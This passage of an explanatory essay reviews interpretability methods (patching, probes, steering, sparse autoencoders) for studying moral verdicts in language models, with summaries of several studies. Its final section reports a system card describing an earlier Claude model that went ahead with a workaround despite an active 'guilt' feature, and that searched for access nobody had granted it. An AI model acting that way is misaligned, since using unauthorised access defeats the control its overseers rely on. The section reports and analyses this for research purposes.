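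There are two ways to patch, and they can give different results. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run on a corrupted text tests whether the copied part is enough to restore the answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the good one tests whether that part is necessary for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". One neuron was enough to restore the behaviour, but the circuit also needed an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier words in the text) and the embeddings of both words.

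Patching needs comparison texts as well. When Liga and colleagues patched between matched moral phrases, the component with the largest effect was a block in the first layer, with an average effect of 0.316. The same block also had the largest effect for phrases about non-moral norms (0.300) and for neutral phrases (0.202). They conclude that the block carries the identity of the changed word and has no special role in moral evaluation.

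Even a well-controlled experiment usually measures an average effect across many texts. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), patching shows that changing a component shifts the outputs on average, whereas the claim that the model needed the component for one particular answer is counterfactual. It is about what the model would have answered to that text if the component had been different and everything else the same.

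Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to read her sister's diary, and the chatbot says yes. A probe can show that her question scored low on the direction. Steering can show that a higher score would have changed the answer to no, but only by using an activation that her question did not produce. Ablating the score comes closest to showing that the model used the direction. But if the verdict changes, the ablation may have disturbed something else, and if it stays the same, the model may have reached it by a second route. If all these experiments agreed, they would identify a cause of the verdict. But a teacher's sleepless night can cause a harsh mark without justifying it, so the experiments would not show that what the direction represents is a reason against reading the diary.

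### The same dilemmas in a base and a tuned model

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied several of these methods to moral verdicts in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Chatbots often change their verdict on an event when someone frames it differently, and the researchers wanted to know where in the network this happens. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

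Their material was 100 dilemmas, half from the manga *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. They wrote each one in three versions of 400 to 900 characters: one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract. They then measured how strongly the model preferred "Yes" to "No" as its next word, using logits, the raw numbers a model computes for each candidate word before it turns them into probabilities:

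score = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

verdict shift = score(sympathetic version) − score(condemning version)

They also trained a probe at each layer to tell sympathetic from condemning versions, and tested it only on dilemmas not used in its training. Because both versions describe the same event, the probe detects the slant of the account, not right and wrong.

| Measurement | Base model | Tuned model |
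|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average verdict shift | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the sympathetic version scored higher | 51 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Cosine between framing and judgment directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probe detected the slant almost equally well in both models, but only the tuned model's answers depended on it. The tuned model's score averaged about −12 for the condemning versions, or odds of roughly 160,000 to one for "No", and 0.10 for the sympathetic ones, or close to even odds. The abstract versions averaged −8. So the model condemned by default, and a sympathetic account typically moved it from a firm "No" to indecision. The median shift was 6.83, well below the average, so the score moved very far on some dilemmas.

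The cosine in the last row compares two directions:

δ_frame = average activation for sympathetic versions − average activation for condemning versions

δ_judge = u_Yes − u_No

The second direction is the difference between the model's weight lists for the two words, which every language model already has for such a choice. A cosine near zero means that a change in slant barely changes the preference for "Yes" over "No", at least if the later layers pass the activation on unchanged. Two random directions in a space of this size (2,560 entries) typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the base model's 0.04 is close to chance. In the tuned model, the cosine stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 and then fell. Konrad and colleagues stress that 0.31 is 8.4 times the base model's figure at the same layer, but because that figure is so close to chance, the ratio means less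 than the rise itself.

Patching showed that the slant had an effect on the tuned model's answer. The researchers copied the activation at the final word fragment of one version into the run on the other version, and computed how much of the gap between the two scores this recovered:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

"Clean" is the score in the run that supplied the activation, and "corrupt" is the score in the run that received it. The group used only the 83 dilemmas with a gap of at least 2. At layer 20, copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the gap, and copying the other way recovered 0.521. With the average scores above, the first patch would move a sympathetic account from 0.1 to about −10.6, and the second would move a condemning account from −12 to about −5.7. Konrad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model's default tendency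 to condemn, which the first patch reinforces and the second opposes.

A patch copies the whole activation, so it can't show which part mattered. The group applied PCA to the differences between sympathetic and condemning activations and removed the first four components. At layer 20 this shrank the verdict shift by 76%, while removing any of 20 random sets of four directions shrank it by at most 23%. Removing the Yes-minus-No direction shrank the shift by only 20% at layer 20, but by 81% at layer 28. The slant is therefore mostly separate from the model's choice between Yes and No in the middle of the network and merges with it in later layers. This means the verdict's dependence on the four components at layer 20 is not automatic, as it is for the Yes-minus-No direction at the last layer.

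The researchers also looked for the components that produce the slant in the answer. The model has 34 layers with 8 attention heads each. They ranked the heads by how far the difference between each head's outputs on the sympathetic and condemning versions pointed towards "Yes", and picked the top ten, which were in layers 23 to 25. Replacing the output of these ten with its average over all the texts cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, a fall of 59%. Doing the same to ten random heads left it at 12.41 on average. Another ten heads worked in the opposite direction, and replacing their output raised the shift to 14.65. The remaining 41% comes from parts of the network that they did not locate.

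The weakest part of the study is the base model's null result. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so its preference between "Yes" and "No" may hardly respond to moral content at all. If so, the model made no judgment in which it could have used the slant. Patching can't help here, because an average shift of 0.04 leaves almost no gap to recover. A fairer test would be to put a few answered questions in the prompt, check that the base model then condemns obvious wrongs, and measure the shift again.

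The result for tuned models is much firmer. Konrad and colleagues tested ten, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and all ten gave higher scores to sympathetic versions, by 3.60 to 17.75 on average. But only one of the ten was compared with its base version, so the claim that instruction tuning creates this dependence rests on a single matched pair.

### A verdict that depends on who tells the story

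The tuned model's verdicts depend on something a probe can read, as the guidance test requires. But an unsympathetic account of an act doesn't make the act wrong. If the verdict from the diary reader's chatbot is "wrong" because her sister described the episode, and would have been "fine" had she described it herself, then evidence that the model uses the direction counts against the verdict.

The researchers' examples complicate this a little. In one dilemma, Hodor, a servant who can barely speak, dies holding a door shut while his companions escape. The sympathetic version praises his courage. The condemning version describes how the family he served used his last clear thought as a tool, and adds that he could not have refused. A reader who is asked "Are these actions justified?" may consistently answer yes to the first version and no to the second, because they focus on different people's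 actions and include different facts. The tuned model's input is also only an account of the event.

Controls suggest that loaded vocabulary is not the whole explanation. In ten dilemmas, the group kept length, style and emotional vocabulary constant across the versions, and the shift was still positive in all ten, averaging 10.78. Replacing the characters' names with labels in 40 dilemmas reduced the shift from 8.96 to 6.19. The model may be responding partly to the choice of facts and the point of view. A careful judge who heard only the defence would also lean towards acquittal, but she would know that she had heard only one side. The abstract version of another dilemma, in which a leader kills most of humanity to save his people from extermination, gives both sides in a few sentences, so it is a better guide to how the model judges the act.

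The sympathetic version did not always raise the model's score. It scored lower than the condemning version in 17 dilemmas, and in 15 of these a wrongdoer was telling his own story. Konrad and colleagues had labelled the dilemmas by narrator without looking at the answers. The average shift in the other 85 dilemmas was 15.22, which implies that the sympathetic version lowered the score by about 5 on average in those 15. The researchers take this to mean that the model tracks the depicted act when the act is plainly wrong. But a first-person confession may also supply more damning detail than an outsider's account.

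Sentiment explains less here than it might seem to. The group wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the difference between the positive and negative descriptions had a cosine of 0.022 with the Yes-minus-No direction, and −0.007 when the prompt asked whether the actions were justified. But the slant that does reach the answer may not act as a moral consideration. Its cosine with the difference between two opposing answer words was 0.31 for "Yes" and "No", 0.16 for "True" and "False", and only 0.09 for "right" and "wrong" and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". Neutral pairs such as "north" and "south" reached 0.05. A sympathetic account seems to increase the model's tendency to agree more than its use of the idea of justification.

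### Why the best direction for reading may be the wrong one for acting

Konrad and colleagues computed δ_frame as a difference of averages, which is not the direction a trained probe would give. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the probe that read best hardly steered the model at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues gave the mathematical reason for this gap between reading and steering in a paper about brain scans, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (*NeuroImage*, 2014).

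They distinguish a pattern from a filter. A pattern describes how a hidden signal s shows up in the measurements, and a filter describes how to recover the signal from them:

h = a·s + noise

ŝ = w · h

Here a is the pattern, w is the filter and ŝ is the estimate of the signal. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), since subtracting the second reading from the first cancels the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only in the first sensor. A surgeon who used large filter weights to locate the signal would look in the wrong place, and a researcher who interprets a probe's weights this way makes the same mistake.

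Suppose one entry of an activation rises with both the wrongness of an act and the grimness of the text, and another rises with grimness alone. The best probe for wrongness subtracts the second entry from the first. This is a sensible way to read wrongness but an odd way to make the model treat an act as worse. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the first entry by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71, as if the act had become more wrong and the text less grim. Adding a vector of the same length along the pattern raises only the first entry, by 1, as a change in wrongness alone would.

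Whether the pattern steers the model better than the probe's direction depends on how the later layers use the activations. If they use only the first entry, the push along the pattern is stronger, by 1 to 0.71. If they also subtract the second entry to cancel the grimness, the push along the probe's direction is stronger, by 1.41 to 1. The activations can't show which of these the later layers do, so researchers have to measure the effect of each push.

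For a filter that recovers a single signal, Haufe and colleagues show how to convert it into the corresponding pattern:

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of measurements varies together. The symbol ∝ means "points the same way as". Filter and pattern coincide only if the separate measurements are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain data.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes on language models. Each is the scaled version of

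w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance matrix within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for noise, and the direction works as a filter. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches that of Δμ, which is the pattern.

Another example from Haufe and colleagues shows the change. Two classes have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which differ only in the first measurement. The noise has variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The table below applies Sadeghi and Becker's formula to these numbers, where τ is the average of the two variances (0.585).

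| λ | Direction | Distance between class averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 4.6 |
| τ | (0.93, 0.38) | 3.4 |
| 10τ | (1.00, 0.05) | 3.0 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 3.0 |

The two classes differ on average only in the first measurement. The best reader still puts twice as much weight on the second, solely because this cancels noise. A push of length 1 along the direction given by these weights moves the first measurement by 0.45.

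Sadeghi and Becker tested three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used true and false answers from the benchmark TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They judged a direction as a probe by how often a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one, and as a steering direction by how far it shifted the model's preference for true answers or positive words. Because stronger steering has larger effects overall, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

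The directions that read best had λ near τ and ranked 96% to 98% of the pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of class means. The directions that steered best had λ between 10τ and 316τ and were much closer to the difference of means. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering were separate from the best for reading and closer to the difference of means.

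The loss from steering with a probe varied by concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did better by 27% to 56%. When the same texts were used for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third, but the separation between reading and steering remained. Most of that separation follows if we assume that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, since the probe directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with that difference.

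This work covered truthfulness, sentiment and whether a model could reach the answer to a factual question, but no moral concepts. There is no particular reason to expect morality to be different, and Zou's result for pleasure and pain also suggests that it isn't, but nobody has yet shown how large the gap is for right and wrong.

A model can also use only part of a direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that they had told to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the probe's direction down into sparse features, which are directions that a separate network learns so that only a few are active on any text. Of the 200 features that mattered most to the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features on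 both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number from the probe's list alone changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's accuracy depended both on the shared features and on those that mattered only to the probe, and its weights did not show which the model was using.

### Steering moral verdicts

Direct attempts to steer moral verdicts are less conclusive than their headline figures suggest. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 284 pairs of unfinished sentences that differ by a short phrase, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, Liga and Yu subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's in ten layers, then added a scaled version of the difference while the model processed the last word of one sentence. They measured the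 change in the model's preference for permissive words such as "acceptable" over restrictive ones such as "wrong".

A change counted as a success only if it went the expected way and exceeded 0.078, a threshold set so that 95% of the changes on neutral prompts about the weather or geography fell below it. At the best strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) passed, compared with at most 3.5% at each of the other five. The researchers chose the best strength using the same pairs they reported results on, which they acknowledge can inflate the 20.1% figure.

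When they nudged only the neurons that differed most between the two sentences, in two late layers, the results looked far stronger. Nudging one neuron per layer "flipped" 89.1% of the pairs, and nudging five flipped all of them. But a flip means that the preference moved by more than 0.039, and a move of that size changes the odds of the permissive words by only about 4%, so the model may still complete the sentence with "wrong". The researchers had also tested each neuron beforehand to find which sign of nudge raised the permissive preference, so the increase isn't surprising. They list random directions as a control still to run, and Liga and Yu later included it in their work with Magnini. The 2025 experiment shows that the model's stance responds to small changes in a few neurons, but not that those neurons determine its stance when they aren't nudged.

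Even where steering works, the layer where a probe reads a concept best may be the wrong layer to steer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason through moral scenarios in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only about one chain of reasoning in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

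The group then trained probes to predict this division of points from the activations of the two open models. The probes predicted best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and at layer 17 in Qwen2.5 (72 billion). To estimate where steering would reduce switching between theories, the group added a direction for consistent reasoning to stored activations at 14 layers of each model. The largest estimated reductions were at layer 6 in Llama (6.7%) and layer 1 in Qwen (8.9%), far from the layers where the probes predicted best.

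Huang and colleagues do not claim to have found the most steerable layers. They computed one direction at the most readable layer and used it at all 14 layers. They measured its effect by reading the altered activations with a probe instead of letting the model continue its reasoning, so the estimate measures how far the push moves the probe's reading but does not show whether the model would reason differently. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers were also almost as readable as the best one.

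The group did steer the models during generation, at the most readable layers, with opposite results in Qwen and Llama. Before steering, answers from consistent reasoning were more accurate than answers from reasoning that switched between theories, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen but reversed it in Llama, where afterwards the answers from consistent reasoning were less accurate, by 0.2 points. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for some of either change.

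A different kind of evidence comes from leaving the model alone and asking whether its internal scores predict what it does. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on the benchmark ETHICS's scenarios about duties and another on its scenarios about consequences. For each new scenario, they computed how confidently the two probes disagreed:

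C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the duty and consequence probes assign to the act being acceptable, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. If the duty probe gives 0.9 and the consequence probe gives 0.1, C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the consequence probe gives 0.45, C falls to 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 because that probe is unsure. The researchers sampled ten answers per scenario, and the models' choices varied more where C was high.

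One would expect this if the models drew on both scores and the scores conflicted, but also if some scenarios were harder, since difficulty could affect the probes and the model separately. Xu and colleagues raise this second possibility, and their later checks showed that the probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. Comparing only scenarios that people find equally hard would remove the concern about difficulty, and rephrasing the scenarios would reduce the concern about surface features.

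## Do sparse features come closer to showing the model's reasons?

Even when a model's verdicts depend on a moral score, the woman who read her sister's diary can't learn from the score whether the model responded to a breach of privacy, a betrayal or just an angry tone. A sparse autoencoder might give researchers a list of such considerations, similar to the three duties ethicists gave the Andersons' program, but with thousands of entries that no one chose in advance.

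### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, one for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. Negative results become zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its number, and a constant vector b:

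ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make this sum small over a very large number of activations:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the penalty, the network learns to rebuild each activation from only a few features. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature values. For the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Yu and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The model's activations have 4,096 entries.

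The toy model's four invented activations illustrate what sparse features can add to a single direction. An autoencoder with four features can rebuild all four activations exactly, using two features for each. The feature names in the table are for convenience, since the autoencoder does not produce names.

| Text | Activation h | "Property" | "Promise" | "Claim respected" | "Claim violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
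| returning a lost wallet | (4, −1) | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| keeping a promise | (−2, 3) | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| stealing a wallet | (2, −3) | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| breaking a promise | (−4, 1) | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

The "property" feature has the direction (0.83, −0.55), and "promise" has the opposite direction. "Claim respected" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), and "claim violated" has the opposite direction. For the stolen wallet, 3.6 × (0.83, −0.55) + 1.4 × (−0.71, −0.71) rounds to the original activation, (2, −3). The theft scored −1.2 on the moral direction v and the broken promise scored −1.6, so these scores differ only in amount. The features also show what kind of claim each act violated, which is much closer to what a person would say about why the act was wrong.

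A feature reads along one direction and writes along another. To detect that an act respects a claim, this encoder takes the dot product of h with a multiple of (0.55, 0.83), the probe's direction for these four texts. The decoder writes along (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the difference between class means. In the terms Haufe and colleagues used for brain scans, the feature's encoder direction is a filter and its decoder direction is a pattern.

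Features have no names after training, so researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which each feature is most active, and have another language model describe what those passages share. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 up to 40 passages per feature, drawn from 50,000 web documents. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first and to assign a moral concern only if the passages strongly supported one, and people then checked the results. In the tuned Llama model, one feature connected with care was labeled "physical suffering" and another "emotional distress". In a Qwen model, the features for care included "bullying and coercion" and "empathy and compassion".

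People can check a label like "physical suffering" against the facts of a case without running the model, which they can't do with a moral score. But many of the labels only name topics. One of the Qwen model's authority features, for example, is labeled "Mentions of government and national leaders", which doesn't count for or against any act. No feature got a confident label for loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited sample of documents.

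### Moral features in 14 models

Yu and colleagues also tested where such directions come from and whether they affect a model's answers. Their 14 models are seven base models and their tuned versions. They computed the directions for the five moral concerns from about 200 one-sentence scenarios per concern, which they assembled by extending a published set with GPT-5-mini. For the main tests they used the directions computed by contrast with breaches of social convention.

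In all seven base models, each of the five directions gave higher scores to Reddit posts about its concern than to comparison posts, so the distinctions must come from predicting text. But they are faint. Even in the base model with the clearest separation, and in the layers where it was largest, a post about a concern outscored a comparison post only about 66% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The effect of tuning varied across model families. It strengthened care in the smaller Llama, weakened all five concerns in the smallest Qwen2.5 and left the 70-billion-parameter Llama almost unchanged.

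Some concerns were also hard to tell apart. The loyalty and authority directions nearly coincided in all 14 models, and in 12 of them fairness lay closer to authority than to care. These directions would therefore be little help to a critic trying to learn whether a model objected to an act as disloyal or as disobedient.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions' effect by adding each one to the activation while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes. They used seven strengths, from −20% to 20% of the activation's usual length. Each item's score was the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 3.5.

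In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score rose nearly in a straight line as the push grew. The exceptions were care and authority in the tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. This response is more regular than in most steering experiments, but Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one that responded best among those with a good straight-line fit. The 68 cases therefore show that some layer responds smoothly, but they are little evidence about the other layers. The effects were also small in some models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the slopes imply that the strongest push raised the rating by about 0.3 points in the tuned version and 0.1 in the base version.

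For the sparse version of the test, the researchers used four models that had trained autoencoders available. For each concern, they picked the ten features with directions closest to the concern's own, added these directions and scaled the sum to length 1. In 17 of 20 cases, pushing along this sum moved the questionnaire scores more than pushing along the original direction did. In the tuned Llama model, the sums moved the answers about loyalty and authority, which the original directions had hardly affected.

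The 17 cases are weaker support for features than they look. Yu and colleagues chose the features because they pointed the same way as the direction they were being compared with, so the sum of ten may be a better estimate of that direction. They also added all ten at once, so the experiment can't show whether adding "physical suffering" alone would change how a model judges an act that hurts someone without changing how it judges an insult. Steering that affects a model more can also damage it more. The tuned Llama lost up to 3.45 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the sparse features, but at most 0.6 with the original directions at the same strengths.

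All of these results concern questionnaire answers, which don't show how a model judges anyone's conduct. A person who gives loyalty a high rating, for example, may still excuse a betrayal. Yu and colleagues also added a direction that runs from authority to care and tested its effect outside the moral questionnaire. On a questionnaire about general values, the answers moved the way moral psychology predicts in 76% of cases. On a question about political views, they did so in only 4 of 14 models, which the researchers attributed to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages models from taking political sides. Both tests still measure attitudes, so the study leaves open whether any feature contributes to a verdict on conduct.

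### Doubts about features as units

A second autoencoder also rebuilds the four activations exactly, like the toy one above. It has one feature for each text ("returning a lost wallet", "keeping a promise", "stealing a wallet" and "breaking a promise"), each pointing in the direction of that text's activation, and only one is active at a time. Training would favor this autoencoder because its feature values add up to at most 4.1 for any text, compared with 5.0 for the one with "property" and "claim violated". But like the copying machine, it only has a list of stored acts, with no consideration that two acts could share.

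Real autoencoders train on far more texts than they have features, so they can't store each text separately, but training still favours narrow features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two effects of this. In feature splitting, several features divide up one concept, so "physical suffering" might become separate features for injury, illness and torture. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a broader one. A feature for lying might then stay inactive on a story about perjury because a perjury feature responds instead. A critic who looked at the inactive feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the lie.

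An autoencoder's settings can also determine what it finds. In one experiment in the survey, researchers generated artificial data from 128 known features. A standard method recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can check which setting is right.

Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the most widely used test suite. At some settings, two of them gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each, from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 versions of the measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measure only how well the autoencoder rebuilds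 activations. For the other versions, random variation mostly hid the differences between designs. The measure of how well labels fit features gave consistent results when repeated, but Chanin could not check it against known features, because those features are artificial and have no meaning in words.

It is also unclear whether sparse features do anything that simpler methods don't. The survey also reports a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, in which the plain difference of class means scored 84.5 and the sparse version 42.3. The two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. In classification, the advantage of sparse features shrank when researchers gave ordinary probes the same information. This objection matters less for finding a model's reasons than for engineering, because a researcher can compute a difference of means only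 for a concept she has already thought of. If an autoencoder turns up "emotional distress" without anyone looking for it, researchers have a candidate reason, even if a probe trained on distress would detect it more accurately.

The most serious doubts concern the features' labels. Liga and colleagues searched 14 autoencoders trained on seven models for features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of the features they found responded much more to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt than to what the prompt was about. When the prompts ended in "morally", 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features that distinguished moral matters from other standards than features that distinguished those standards from one another. Without that word, this held for only 3. A researcher who had seen only the prompts with "morally" could easily have labelled these features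 "moral judgement".

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis to be tested on new passages, including ones chosen to expose its errors. They also report that, in several settings, autoencoders trained on language models with randomised weights scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those trained on language models with learned weights. So a good score doesn't establish that a feature reflects anything the language model has learned.

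Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that researchers should also look at what the feature adds to the model's internal state. They compared the direction each feature adds with the weights the model uses to score next words, and tested whether the words it favoured formed a coherent group. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of the features passed, by thresholds that Liu and Deng set themselves. Switching off features that passed in one of these models and in a Llama model changed the model's preference for the favoured word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer. Switching off comparable features that failed changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The features that failed may have other effects, such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to, which a label based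 on passages where the feature is active would not reveal.

Switching a feature off also takes some care. The safest way is to subtract only its own contribution from the original activation:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

If a researcher instead replaces h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, she also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so she can't tell which change altered the answer. Even an edit that avoids this problem may change the answer through a computation that the model doesn't normally use.

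### Common, prominent or causal

Researchers who trust their labels can count how many of a model's active units concern ethics. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 moral prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, and they interpret the count cautiously. They used Transluce, a platform that lists a model's most active neurons (single units inside a layer, not sparse features) with a verbal description of each. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a term from a fixed list.

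About 5% of the listed neurons counted as ethics-related, whatever the type of prompt, but their rank varied much more. On the 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third in the list. On other dilemmas and role-playing prompts, it was typically ninth. Many of the other neurons near the top of the lists matched the prompt's setting, such as the lever or other means of diverting the tram.

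A third measurement was the model's answer in each case. The model recommended diverting the tram in 19 of the 31 cases, letting it run on in one, and made no definite recommendation in the other 11. It expressed less confidence when answering several of the versions that specified who the people were.

Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things to audit: how common ethics-related neurons are, how prominent they are, what the model answers, and what causes the answer. They measured only the first three. Their 5% could therefore understate or overstate how much moral considerations affect the answer. A doctor deciding whether to amputate a leg may reach an ethical decision by thinking about infection and blood flow, without thinking of the word "ethics". Similarly, neurons described in terms of injury or number could carry the morally relevant facts of a trolley case. And a highly ranked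 neuron may have no influence on the answer, because its later effect depends on weights that the ranking ignores.

Liga and colleagues did intervene, on short phrases, and their results show that the parts of a model that affect a verdict need not identify the standard behind it. In each of 14 models, they found the ten attention heads that most affected moral answers. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing these heads reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. But the same heads accounted for just as large a share of the effect on judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence.

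Liga and colleagues also tested how much the verdict depends on the models' information about which standard is at stake, by removing the direction that carries this information in eight models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2% to 11%, and other preferences fell less or not at all. Removing the sparse features or neurons that separate moral from other standards had a similar effect (5% to 10%) in some models. So in these models, the components with a large effect on the verdict respond similarly to a theft and a rude remark, and the information that distinguishes the two has a small effect. The heads may still carry the particular reason in what they copy from the words that differ between the two phrases, such as "comforting" and "mocking". If so, that reason would not show up in a count of moral components.

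### A feature for guilt and a feature for risk

More striking evidence of moral features comes from a much more capable model doing practical tasks, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited set of partners for cyber defence in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model analyses its activations when it overstepped its instructions. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The analysis covers earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version behaved this way much less often and less severely.

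In one training task, a bug had left the model without a tool that the task required. While the model was planning a workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model went ahead anyway. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as morally wrong.

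If that description is right, the episode clearly shows a model that has a moral concept but does not act on it. But the label and the timing are the only evidence for that description. The feature might have made the act less likely without preventing it, or had no effect on the choice. It is also unclear what the model would have felt guilty about, since the tool was missing because of someone else's mistake.

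Anthropic tested causal effects more directly with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the model lacked the access it needed for a task and went looking for access that nobody had given it. The feature was active on and off during this search. When the researchers amplified the feature strongly, the model usually stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. When they pushed the feature the other way, the model also searched for access less often, but this time because it no longer considered the idea and did the task by ordinary means.

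In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made the bad act more likely, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that these features represent the risky act and also have a negative association. A moderate increase may therefore make the act more salient, so the model does it more often, while a strong increase triggers a refusal. Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions closest to the feature for risky code were all negative and intense. But the closest had a cosine of only 0.13 with that feature, an angle of more than 80 degrees, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

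A consideration against an act doesn't behave like this. Stronger evidence that a plan is dangerous may not outweigh the reasons for the plan, but it shouldn't make the plan more attractive. A warning can sometimes give people an idea, as when a child puts beans up his nose after being told not to. The warning then explains the act but wasn't a reason for it. The feature for risky code seems to work partly as a consideration and partly as a suggestion, and its label doesn't show which role is stronger in a given case.

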